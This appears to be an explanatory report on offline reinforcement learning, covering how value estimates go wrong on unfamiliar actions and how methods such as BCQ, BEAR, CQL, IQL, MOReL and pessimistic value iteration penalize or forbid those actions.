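# Pessimism Toward Unfamiliar Actions in Offline Reinforcement Learning as a Model for Safety

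## What is offline reinforcement learning, and why do unfamiliar actions cause trouble?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. The agent ordinarily learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" reinforcement learning in older papers), it instead learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, such as hospital treatment histories or logs of human driving, and takes no actions of its own until training is over. Medicine is the usual example of why this is useful. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a partly trained program cannot be allowed to treat patients, but records of physicians' treatments already exist.

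An offline algorithm learns only from a dataset of actions somebody has already taken, but it must also estimate the value of actions the dataset does not contain. Standard algorithms tend to value those actions far too highly, so most offline methods forbid or penalize them. This is a concrete version of a much more general safety rule, that an agent should treat whatever nobody has tried as bad.

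### The basic terms

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the position and speed of each joint, the action a set of forces on the joints, and the reward mainly forward speed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards.

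A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. Learning algorithms turn this equation into an update, the Bellman backup. They take a recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), compute the right-hand side from their current estimates, and move the estimate of Q(s, a) towards the result. Updating an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called bootstrapping. In large problems, a neural network holds the estimates, and it will output a number for any state and action, even if the data contain nothing similar. When actions are continuous, as with forces on a joint,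 an algorithm can't check every action to find the maximum, so actor-critic algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output an action with a high estimated value.

In offline reinforcement learning, the dataset is a fixed collection of transitions. The behavior policy is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the dataset, such as that of a physician, a driver, or an earlier version of the program. The support is the set of state-action pairs with non-zero probability under the data distribution. An action is unsupported in a given state if the pair falls outside this set (many papers write "out-of-distribution"). Coverage is how much of what a given policy would visit appears in the dataset.

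The simplest use of such data is behavior cloning, which ignores the rewards and trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, over a task of H steps. Levine and colleagues restate an older result that the bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can carry the policy into states the data don't cover, where it may keep making mistakes until the task ends. If the learner could collect correct actions for the states it actually reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

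Cloning also isn't designed to do better than its data. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to try to improve on the behavior policy, so it has to depart from that policy somewhere. This causes trouble because the algorithm must predict the results of courses of action that differ from the recorded ones.

### How a maximum selects the errors

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the problem its usual name, extrapolation error, meaning the error of a learned value estimate at state-action pairs that the data do not cover. They traced it to three sources. First, the pair may be absent from the data, so the estimate depends on how the network generalises from similar pairs. Second, the dataset may hold too few samples of a random transition to give the right probabilities. Third, training weights each pair by how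 often it occurs in the dataset, so the fit may be poor at the pairs the new policy would visit.

An error of this kind can make the unfamiliar action look too bad as easily as too good. The bias comes from the maximum in the backup. Suppose a state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0. The dataset contains one of them, and its estimate is correct. The other nine are unsupported, and their estimates have independent random errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the largest of the nine averages about 1.49, and the backup uses the maximum. The maximum is correct only if all nine errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 512. Otherwise, the agent prefers an action about which it has no data.

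The backup then passes the error on to the estimates for earlier states. Suppose every state is like this one, all rewards are 0, and the nine unsupported estimates always scatter around the estimate for the recorded action.

1. After the first round, the highest estimate in each state averages 1.49, though the true value is 0.
2. In the second round the recorded action inherits the discounted value of the state it leads to, 0.99 × 1.49, or about 1.47. The nine unsupported estimates scatter around that figure, and the highest averages about 2.96.
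3. After ten rounds the highest estimate is near 14, and after a hundred near 94. It settles where V = 1.49 + 0.99V, which is to say close to 150.

By then the recorded action has an estimated value of about 147, even though its true value is zero and the data cover it perfectly. Errors that started at unsupported actions have spread to the supported ones. The discount factor has a large effect; at γ = 0.9 the same process stops near 15. The number of actions matters less, since going from nine unsupported actions to 99 raises the average maximum only from about 1.5 to 2.5.

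The same accumulation appears in general form in Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Write ζₖ(s, a) for the total error after k rounds and δₖ(s, a) for the new error that round k introduces. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

Each update carries back discounted errors from the next state and adds new ones. The new error, δ, should be large at unsupported actions because training never directly reduces the error there.

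The worked example is mild in one respect, because it keeps each new error the same size. If the network instead overestimated by a fixed proportion, say 5 per cent of the current estimate, each round would multiply the estimates by 0.99 × 1.05, or roughly 1.04, and they would grow without limit. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that this unbounded growth can happen wherever the update uses extrapolated estimates.

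The problem can also occur without neural networks. The same paper contains a deterministic example with two states and two actions, in which the only reward is 1 for taking the second action in the first state. The dataset contains only the two transitions of the best policy, which takes the second action in the first state and then the first action in the second state to return. An older method that estimates values by averaging over similar recorded states learns correct values for both recorded pairs. But it has only one example of each action, so it assigns that example's value to the action in both states. At γ = 0.99, the second action gets an estimated value of about 50.3 and the first about 49.7. The agent therefore always takes the second action and stays in the second state, earning nothing. The method fails despite optimal data because it relies on its estimate for a state-action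 pair that is not in the dataset.

An agent that learns by trial corrects such mistakes when it tries the overrated action, gets less reward than expected, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful in this setting, because they lead the agent to explore regions it knows little about. An offline agent never tries the action during training, so the estimate goes uncorrected and the next backup builds on it.

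Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the backup evaluates only states that occur in the dataset, so only the action can be unfamiliar. This limits the damage during training, but not at deployment, where a policy that takes an unsupported action may reach a state unlike any in the dataset, and no data supports its behavior from then on.

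### The first failure experiments

Before 2018 it was reasonable to expect standard algorithms to cope. Q-learning is "off-policy": in principle it can learn from data that any policy collected. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a leading actor-critic algorithm of the time, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. One agent gathered experience in the environment. A second agent, running the same algorithm, learned from that experience without acting. They compared three datasets:

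- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the second then learned from everything it had stored. This tested whether a large and varied dataset is enough.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side on the same store of transitions as it filled up. The difference was that one of them had chosen the actions.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent, acting as the expert, supplied a million transitions.

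The offline agent did markedly worse than the agent behind the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, yet a large gap still appeared in every trial. The offline agent failed to learn from the expert data, even though that data contained only good behavior. It soon moved to actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates rose sharply. Further runs on other simulated robots showed the same pattern.

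Kumar and colleagues found the same failure the following year with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's returns were negative while its Q-values were large and positive, and adding more data of the same kind did not eliminate the discrepancy. Kumar and Singh (2021) report in *Offline reinforcement learning* that the estimates reached around 10¹⁰ in some cases, while the return was negative in every case. At a discount of 0.99, a true value of that size would require a reward of 100 million at every step. The overestimate is far larger than the 150 in the worked example, and it fits the case in which errors grow in proportion to the estimates.

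Levine and colleagues also describe an "unlearning" effect, in which the return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. A larger dataset does not remove this effect, although it resembles overfitting, in which a model memorizes a small sample. The problem is not limited to robots with continuous actions and also occurs in Atari games, where actions are discrete. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing methods on several of these games, using data from a single behavior policy, and found that the methods performed worse than that policy.

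These results alone do not prove that unsupported actions cause the trouble, since an offline dataset also differs from live experience in other ways. A policy that picks every action with equal probability leaves no action unsupported in the states it visits, so if the explanation is right, an algorithm with no safeguard should do much better on data from such a policy. Kumar and colleagues found that such an algorithm often did well on random data but failed on near-optimal data, which contain no examples of mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues likewise found that DDPG succeeded on two small tasks, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, with only 5,000 steps of random behavior. They add that random behavior can adequately explore such small problems but generally not larger ones.

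Standard methods do not always fail offline. Levine and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts using Q-learning, although further practice improved it considerably. Success depends largely on whether the data include the actions that the maximum would otherwise overrate. Data from a careful expert are the least likely to include them, which is a problem for learning safe behavior from good examples.

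### Constraints, and the rule under study

So far the only thing at stake has been reward. Safety problems usually add a limit of some kind, and the standard way to write one down is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step now carries a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the expected total cost within a limit d:

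maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

A flat prohibition is the case in which forbidden states have a cost of 1, all others have a cost of 0, and d is 0. Often nobody has written the cost function down, and constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to recover it from demonstrations that obey the constraint. For example, a warehouse robot might have records of workers who never cross a certain strip of floor. The strip may be dangerous, or it may not lead anywhere the workers wanted to go. There are several inference rules for deciding whether the robot should treat behavior missing from the demonstrations as forbidden.

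One possible answer is novelty-averse safety, the rule this report examines, under which an agent should treat anything untested as unsafe until shown otherwise. Offline reinforcement learning has its own version, which Kumar and Singh describe as a "safe" strategy (their quotation marks). The algorithm assigns unseen outcomes a low value, so a policy that relies on them looks poor and training steers away from it. The general term is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of whatever the data leave uncertain.

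The rule is hard to judge as a maxim because it leaves open how different something must be to count as untested, how bad to assume it is, and how much is lost by being cautious. Researchers have to settle these questions when they implement the rule in an offline algorithm. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) keeps the agent to actions that resemble the recorded ones, conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of other actions, and researchers can adjust how strongly each method does this. They have measured the return of such methods on datasets ranging from random to expert, and the failures of unprotected algorithms show what happens without the rule. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which studies teams of agents, still uses conservative values to counter the overestimation of unsupported actions. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*,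 Kim and Oh (2026) set out to correct estimates that have become too pessimistic.

The case for pessimism here is narrower than the maxim suggests, because pessimism can help even when unfamiliar actions are good on average. In the worked example, the nine unsupported actions were exactly as good as the recorded one, and distrusting them helped because taking the maximum selects the action whose value is most overestimated. An unfamiliar action's low estimate reflects a lack of evidence about its reward, not evidence of harm. In constraint inference there may also be evidence of harm, since the demonstrators may have avoided a state because they knew it was forbidden.

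## How do the methods forbid or penalize unfamiliar actions?

Overestimated actions cause errors in both the backup and the policy update, and offline algorithms differ mainly in which of these steps they change. Behavior constraints limit which actions the policy can choose. Conservative value methods lower the value estimates without constraining the policy directly. In-sample methods use only recorded actions in the backup, and model-based methods build a simulator from the data and penalize the parts of it that the data do not cover. The original algorithms date from 2018 to 2021, and work published in 2026 still builds on them.

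### BCQ: choosing among likely actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018, restricts the maximum in the backup. In a problem small enough to store every Q-value in a table, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where η is the learning rate and "recorded" means that the pair (s′, a′) occurs in the dataset. The rest is ordinary Q-learning. In the earlier example with one recorded action and nine unsupported ones, this maximum has a single candidate, whose estimate is correct, so no error accumulates.

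This rule treats an action as familiar if the data contains even one record of it in that exact state. One record is enough in a deterministic environment, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a random environment, the rule can allow an action whose estimated value is far too high because its only recorded outcome was lucky.

A table is no use for a robot whose joints never return to exactly the same positions. The full algorithm therefore needs a measure of similarity. BCQ gets one from a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative network that learns to produce actions like those recorded in similar states. Each training step runs as follows:

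1. The algorithm draws a batch of recorded transitions and trains the generative network to reproduce the recorded actions.
2. For each next state s′, the generative network proposes n candidate actions.
3. A perturbation network shifts each candidate by at most Φ, towards a higher estimated value.
4. Two Q-networks score every candidate. The score is a weighted average of the two estimates, with most of the weight on the lower one.
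5. Both Q-networks move towards r plus γ times the best candidate's score, and the perturbation network adjusts to find higher values next time.

When the trained agent acts, it generates and shifts candidate actions in the same way and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The weighting in step 4 adds some caution. The two networks tend to disagree about states that the data hardly cover, so a score close to the lower estimate steers the policy away from those states.

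The settings n and Φ control how strict the method is. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ amounts to behavior cloning. If n grows without limit and Φ covers the whole range of actions, it becomes ordinary Q-learning. Between these extremes, BCQ excludes many rare actions as well as absent ones. With ten candidates (n = 10), an action that makes up 10 per cent of the behavior policy's choices in a state has about a 65 per cent chance of appearing among them, and one that makes up 1 per cent has about a 10 per cent chance. The agent can't choose an action that is neither among the candidates nor within Φ of one, however high its estimated value.

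### BEAR: matching the support

Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that BCQ was too strict, because a policy built from samples of the behavior policy tends to copy its probabilities as well as its range of actions. Their alternative, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), relies on a distinction between two kinds of constraint. Density matching requires the learned policy to choose each action about as often as the behavior policy did. Support matching requires only that the learned policy choose actions to which the behavior policy gave a reasonable probability, and it may choose them as often as it likes. Formally, BEAR looks for a policy in the set

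Π_ε = { π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever π_β(a|s) < ε }

where π_β is the behavior policy and ε a small threshold.

Suppose the behavior policy picks each of ten actions 10 per cent of the time and one of them is much better than the rest. A policy that has to match the density must still act almost at random, even though the best action is clear from the data. Support matching with ε = 0.05 lets the policy take the best action every time. The two rules differ much less if the behavior policy is an expert that nearly always takes the same action, since both then allow little else.

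A small grid world in the same paper illustrates the trade-off. The task is to reach the bottom-left corner, but the behavior policy mostly travels to the bottom-right, with a little random exploration. Unrestricted backups carried large errors from poorly covered cells into well-covered ones. Backups that followed only the behavior policy kept errors down, but the result was far from optimal because that policy usually goes to the wrong corner. Restricting backups to a suitable set of policies confined most of the error with little loss of optimality.

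BEAR can't check membership of Π_ε directly, because the behavior policy is unknown. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions, here one from the data and one from the learned policy:

MMD² = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

A kernel function measures how similar any two actions are. With many samples, MMD measures differences in density. Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that with few samples it hardly distinguishes a distribution from a uniform one over the same support, which makes it a rough test of support. Four or five samples worked best.

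In each training step, BEAR samples several actions from the current policy in the next state. It scores each action by a weighted average of its Q-estimates, again giving the most weight to the lowest, and builds the target from the highest score. It then updates the policy to maximize the lowest Q-estimate, with a limit of 0.05 on the average MMD. A multiplier enforces the limit, rising while the MMD is above it and falling while the MMD is below it. When Kumar and colleagues replaced MMD with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two densities differ, the method did worse on data from a partly trained policy.

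BEAR is defined with a limit on how far the policy can move from the data, but in one reimplementation it acted as a large penalty for that distance. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented it with the recommended threshold and found that the multiplier kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the limit. Even a policy that met the limit could take unsupported actions in some states, because the limit applies to an average over all the states in a batch.

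### BRAC and TD3+BC: penalizing distance from the data

Wu and colleagues drew the natural conclusion and made the penalty explicit. Their framework, behavior-regularized actor-critic (BRAC), has a version called policy regularization, in which the actor maximizes

E[ Q(s, a) ] − α · D( π(·|s), π_β(·|s) )

where D measures the difference between the learned policy and the behavior policy in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A version called value penalty also subtracts the difference inside the backup, so that the target becomes

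r + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − α · D( π(·|s′), π_β(·|s′) ) ]

Policy regularization penalizes the agent only for departing from the data in the current state, whereas a value penalty also lowers an action's Q-value by the discounted sum of the penalties for later departures. A penalty of 0.1 at each future step adds up to nearly 10 at γ = 0.99, so the agent avoids a familiar action that would commit it to unfamiliar ones later.

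Results are mixed on whether the value penalty or policy regularization works better. Wu and colleagues found similar performance, with a slight advantage for the value penalty. *FOCAL* (2020), which trains one agent on fixed data from many related tasks, found that on harder tasks the value penalty had to be extremely strong to converge and drove Q-values far below zero, while policy regularization left them close to the true values. But because policy regularization does not correct the backup, Q-values can still diverge. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that this can happen under mild assumptions, and adds a gradient penalty to the training of the value estimates.

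The choice of D determines which actions count as unfamiliar. Under the KL divergence, the penalty for a policy that always takes one action is ln(1/p), where p is the probability of that action under the behavior policy. The penalty is 0.1 at p = 0.9, 2.3 at p = 0.1, 4.6 at p = 0.01 and infinite at p = 0. An exact KL penalty therefore forbids unsupported actions, but it also penalizes well-covered ones, including the best of the ten equally common actions in the BEAR example. In practice, Wu and colleagues usually have to estimate π_β with a cloned policy, and a clone that outputs a bell curve gives every action some probability, which makes the penalty finite. The Wasserstein distance, another option in BRAC, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it penalizes an unsupported action very little if that action is close to a recorded one.

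Fujimoto and Gu reduced the approach to one extra term in 2021. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, an improved version of the DDPG algorithm that failed in the early experiments, and adds behavior cloning to the actor's objective. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the objective in the same form as BRAC:

maximize E over recorded (s, a) of [ Q(s, π(s)) − α · (π(s) − a)² ]

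The algorithm measures unfamiliarity as the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. It leaves the backup unchanged and needs no separate model of the behavior policy, so it is easy to implement and adds almost no computation.

Squared distance works poorly as a penalty when the data contain several good but different actions. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1). A policy that steers to either side gets an average penalty of 2, while one that steers straight ahead (0) gets only 1, although no driver did so. Unless the Q-estimate for driving straight ahead is clearly lower, the penalty leads the policy to an unsupported action.

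Every method in this group also has a strength setting that greatly affects the result. Wu and colleagues searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths for each variant, and chose the best by running the trained policies in the real environment. An engineer who works offline because trials are dangerous can't choose the setting that way.

### CQL: lowering the values

A behavior constraint can keep a policy away from an overestimated action without correcting the estimate. Kumar and colleagues showed this in 2020 by training BEAR on data from an expert Hopper policy. They sampled random actions in the recorded states and compared the highest estimate among them with the estimate for the recorded action. The highest random-action estimate was always greater, the gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse. Under their conservative Q-learning (CQL) method, the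 recorded action generally had the higher estimate. Kumar's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* (2023), presents this as the advantage of conservative estimates over his earlier work on BEAR, since the algorithm no longer has to confine the policy to the support of the data.

CQL adds one term to the usual loss for the Q-values:

minimize over Q: α · ( E over a from μ of [Q(s, a)] − E over a from π_β of [Q(s, a)] ) + ½ · E over recorded (s, a) of [ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

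Here y is the ordinary Bellman target, and μ is an action distribution that the algorithm chooses. The added term lowers the values of actions likely under μ and raises the values of actions likely under the behavior policy.

In a table, it is possible to work out the effect exactly. For one action in one state, the parts of the loss that contain its Q-value are

α · (μ − π_β) · Q + ½ · π_β · (Q − y)²

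At the minimum the derivative is zero, so α(μ − π_β) + π_β(Q − y) = 0. Dividing by π_β and rearranging gives the update:

Q(s, a) = y − α · ( μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose a state has two actions, and the behavior policy took the common one 90 per cent of the time and the rare one 10 per cent, so π_β = (0.9, 0.1). Let μ = (0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.1.

- **Common action.** The ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Subtracting 1 gives −0.444, so the action gains 0.044.
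- **Rare action.** The ratio is 0.5/0.1, which is 5. Subtracting 1 gives 4, so the action loses 0.4.

Averaged over the behavior policy's choices, the changes cancel, because 0.9 × 0.044 and 0.1 × 0.4 are both about 0.04. For a policy that takes the two actions equally often, they lower the estimated value by 0.178 on average. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates this kind of reduction with the Pearson chi-squared divergence, Σ(π − π_β)²/π_β, when μ is the learned policy. The divergence is zero only if the learned policy exactly matches the behavior policy's probabilities. In that sense CQL penalizes differences in density, even though it doesn't explicitly constrain the policy. The reduction recurs at every backup, so if every state were like this one and γ were 0.99, the policy's estimated value would end up about 17.8 too low.

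Kumar and colleagues also considered a harsher version without the term that raises the estimates for recorded actions. With the same numbers, the estimate for the common action would fall by 0.056 and the estimate for the rare one by 0.5. The milder version can overestimate the value of a well-covered action, so CQL is cautious about the policy as a whole and not about each action.

CQL's penalty depends on how rare an action is relative to the alternatives, not on the number of records. If α stays the same, an action with a 10 per cent share loses 0.4 whether the dataset holds ten examples of it or ten thousand. Ten thousand examples would normally be enough to learn what the action does, but CQL still penalizes it just as much for being rare.

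The formula also breaks down for an action that is absent from the data. In the example, the rare action's estimate falls by 4.9 if its share is 1 per cent and by 49.9 if its share is 0.1 per cent. At zero, the squared term for that action disappears from the training loss, and the penalty can lower the estimate without limit. Kumar and colleagues assume in their derivation that the behavior policy gives every action some probability, and they note that an implementation can clamp the estimates to a fixed range. A neural network does not store each estimate separately, so lowering one value also shifts nearby ones. The tabular formula gives only the direction in which an unsupported action's value moves. How far it falls in practice depends on α, the network and the length of training.

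The version in common use chooses μ to concentrate on actions with high current estimates. The added term then becomes

α · [ log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) − E over a from π_β of [Q(s, a)] ]

CQL pushes down each action's estimate in proportion to exp Q(s, a). If one unsupported action out of ten has an estimate of 3 and the other nine have estimates of 0, the unsupported action receives about 69 per cent of the downward pressure. CQL therefore puts the most pressure on the actions that the maximum would otherwise select.

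Training alternates between updating the Q-network on the combined loss and a standard actor update. Kumar and colleagues report that the change takes about 20 lines of code. With continuous actions, the algorithm must approximate the sum by sampling. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that the official code draws ten actions from each sampling distribution, and that raising this to 50, lowering the learning rate and changing the activation function together improved the results significantly.

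### IQL: never asking about an unrecorded action

CQL has to evaluate unsupported actions in order to lower their values. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates them during training. Using only the next recorded action to compute each target would also avoid evaluating them, but it would give the value of the behavior policy, which averages over good and bad choices, and the aim is to improve on that policy.

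IQL gets around this by training a second network, V(s), to estimate something close to the value of the best recorded action in each state. It minimizes a lopsided squared error over the recorded pairs:

E[ w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ], with w = τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and w = 1 − τ if it is below

At τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, and V(s) approaches the highest value among the supported actions. Suppose that in some state, 90% of the recorded actions have a value of 0 and 10% have a value of 10. The average is 1, but V(s) is 5 at τ = 0.9 and about 9.2 at τ = 0.99. V(s) therefore falls short of the full value of a good but rare action, and a higher τ reduces the shortfall.

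Each training step has three parts:

1. The algorithm fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with the lopsided error.
2. It moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · V(s′), which involves no choice of next action.
3. It trains the policy by behavior cloning, but gives each recorded action a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s).

The policy copies the recorded actions that turned out better than expected and largely ignores the others. An unsupported action gets neither a bonus nor a penalty, since no training step uses its value. This protects the value estimates but doesn't guarantee that the policy chooses only supported actions. The policy is a network that generalizes from examples, and if it outputs a single bell curve, it can center that curve between two good recorded actions, as in the obstacle example.

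### MOReL and MOPO: pessimism inside a simulator

Model-based methods use the data to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any state and action. The agent can then practice in the model instead of the real environment. An optimizer will exploit errors in the model just as it exploits errors in Q-values, so these methods need a way to handle states and actions that the data do not cover.

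Fujimoto and colleagues' tabular analysis is a precursor to these methods. They proved that ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset solves an altered decision problem, in which every state-action pair missing from the dataset leads to a final state and gives a reward equal to the pair's initial value in the table. An optimistic initial value therefore draws the agent towards unrecorded actions, and a very low one keeps it away.

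MOReL, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2020, deliberately gives unfamiliar actions a low value. It trains several models on the same data and measures the largest distance between their predictions for each state and action. If the distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL classes the pair as unknown. An unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 1, arriving there is worth −100. MOReL applies no penalty to pairs below the threshold. The agent then trains in this altered simulator with a standard planning or policy-learning method.

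MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, appeared in the same year and uses a graded penalty:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)

MOPO sets the uncertainty u(s, a) to the widest spread of outcomes that any of its several models predicts. The agent starts short simulated runs from recorded states and trains on a mixture of simulated and real transitions.

The two methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 1.5 and no uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 1, with no difference in what follows. At λ = 1, MOPO selects the unfamiliar action, because 3 − 1 is more than 1.5. If the unfamiliar action's uncertainty exceeds MOReL's threshold, the action leads to the absorbing state and its reward hardly matters, so MOReL selects the familiar one. Both methods use the models to estimate where the models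 are unreliable, but models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

### Successors in 2026

Recent work on behavior constraints has returned to BEAR's aim of matching the support, using better generative models. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *LASER* that a KL penalty holds the policy too close to the data, while MMD and Wasserstein penalties can still allow unsupported actions. Their method, like its predecessors DSRL and ReFORM, builds the constraint into the policy. A decoder network learns to turn points from a simple region, such as a ball, into actions like those recorded in a given state. The policy chooses a point in that region, and the decoder converts it to an action. If the decoder is accurate, every point gives a supported action, and the policy can choose any of them with any probability. BCQ also used a generative model, but it picked from a handful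 of random candidates. A policy that searches the region directly can choose a good action that random sampling would rarely produce.

Staying within the support doesn't remove every error. In a simple navigation task from the same work, a policy with only the support constraint settled on a false peak in the Q-values and left the agent stuck against a wall. LASER therefore also rewards entropy, which encourages the policy to spread its choices, and with this addition the agent got around the wall. The support constraint still depends on the decoder, which can output unsupported actions if it is badly trained.

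*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds caution to existing algorithms. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and shifts it slightly in the direction that raises a lower bound on its value. The lower bound is the mean of two Q-estimates minus β times half the difference between them. The paper sets β to 1, which makes the bound equal to the smaller estimate, so estimates of 10 and 6 give 8 − 2 = 6. Earlier methods also took the smaller of two estimates, and BCQ used a softened form of this. The paper's new step is to use the shifted action in both the backup and the policy update. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training. The paper tests the addition on TD3+BC and on Diffusion-QL, whose policy is a diffusion model.

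The table groups the methods by how they treat unfamiliar actions. It lists BEAR as a graded penalty because BEAR behaved like one in Wu and colleagues' tests.

| Approach | Method | What counts as unfamiliar | What happens to it | What the method must estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prohibition | BCQ | An action the generative network does not propose | The policy can't choose it, apart from a shift of at most Φ | The actions the behavior policy is likely to take |
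| Hard prohibition | LASER | An action the decoder can't produce | The policy can't choose it | A decoder that covers the support and nothing else |
| Hard prohibition | MOReL | A pair on which the models disagree by more than a threshold | It leads to an absorbing state with reward −κ | Disagreement between models of the environment |
| Graded penalty | BEAR | An action with behavior probability below ε | A penalty rises while the policy exceeds the MMD limit | Distance between two small sets of actions |
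| Graded penalty | BRAC | A departure from the behavior policy, as D measures it | The actor's objective falls, and in one version the backup target too | The divergence D, usually through a cloned policy |
| Graded penalty | TD3+BC | An action far from the recorded one | The actor's objective falls with squared distance | Nothing beyond the Q-values |
| Graded penalty | CQL | An action more likely under μ than under the behavior policy | Its Q-value falls by α(μ/π_β − 1) | A soft maximum of Q over all actions |
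| Graded penalty | MOPO | A pair with a wide spread of predicted outcomes | Its reward falls by λu | The size of the model's error |
| Avoidance of the query | IQL | Any action without a record | Training never uses its value | A high expectile (the lopsided average V) of recorded actions' values |

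## What does pessimism guarantee in theory?

Practical methods measure unfamiliarity in different ways, some of them rough. Proofs about pessimism usually assume a cleaner rule, in which the penalty on an action is an upper limit on the error in its estimated value. An agent that follows this rule does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover thoroughly. This guarantee does not extend to better policies that the data leave out, so theorists disagree about whether pessimism is the best rule for offline learning.

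### Pessimistic value iteration

The standard analysis comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It begins at the last step and works backwards. At each step h it does the following:

1. It estimates from the data the expected reward of each action plus the value of the state that follows.
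2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) for the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. It clips the result to the range between 0 and the most reward that the remaining steps could give.
4. It picks the action with the highest score in each state, and uses that score as the state's value when it moves back a step.

The penalty must be large enough to cover the error of the estimate in line 1. More exactly, there must be a probability of at least 1 − ξ that the error is no larger than Γ for every state, action and step at once. Whenever that holds,

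V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 · Σₕ E over π* of [ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ]

where π* is the optimal policy, π̂ is the learned one, and V* and V^π̂ are their values from the starting state. The expectation runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. Uncertainty anywhere else drops out of the bound, although the algorithm doesn't know in advance which path is the optimal one.

In the proof, overestimates cause loss along the learned policy's own path because taking the maximum favors overrated actions, an effect Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. The agent can also lose reward when an underestimate on the optimal policy's path turns it away from a good action. If the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, its loss is at most the sum of the overestimates on its own path and the underestimates on the optimal path. Subtracting Γ removes every overestimate and limits each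 underestimate to 2Γ, because an estimate that was already too low by up to Γ is lowered by another Γ. Summing 2Γ along the optimal path gives the bound.

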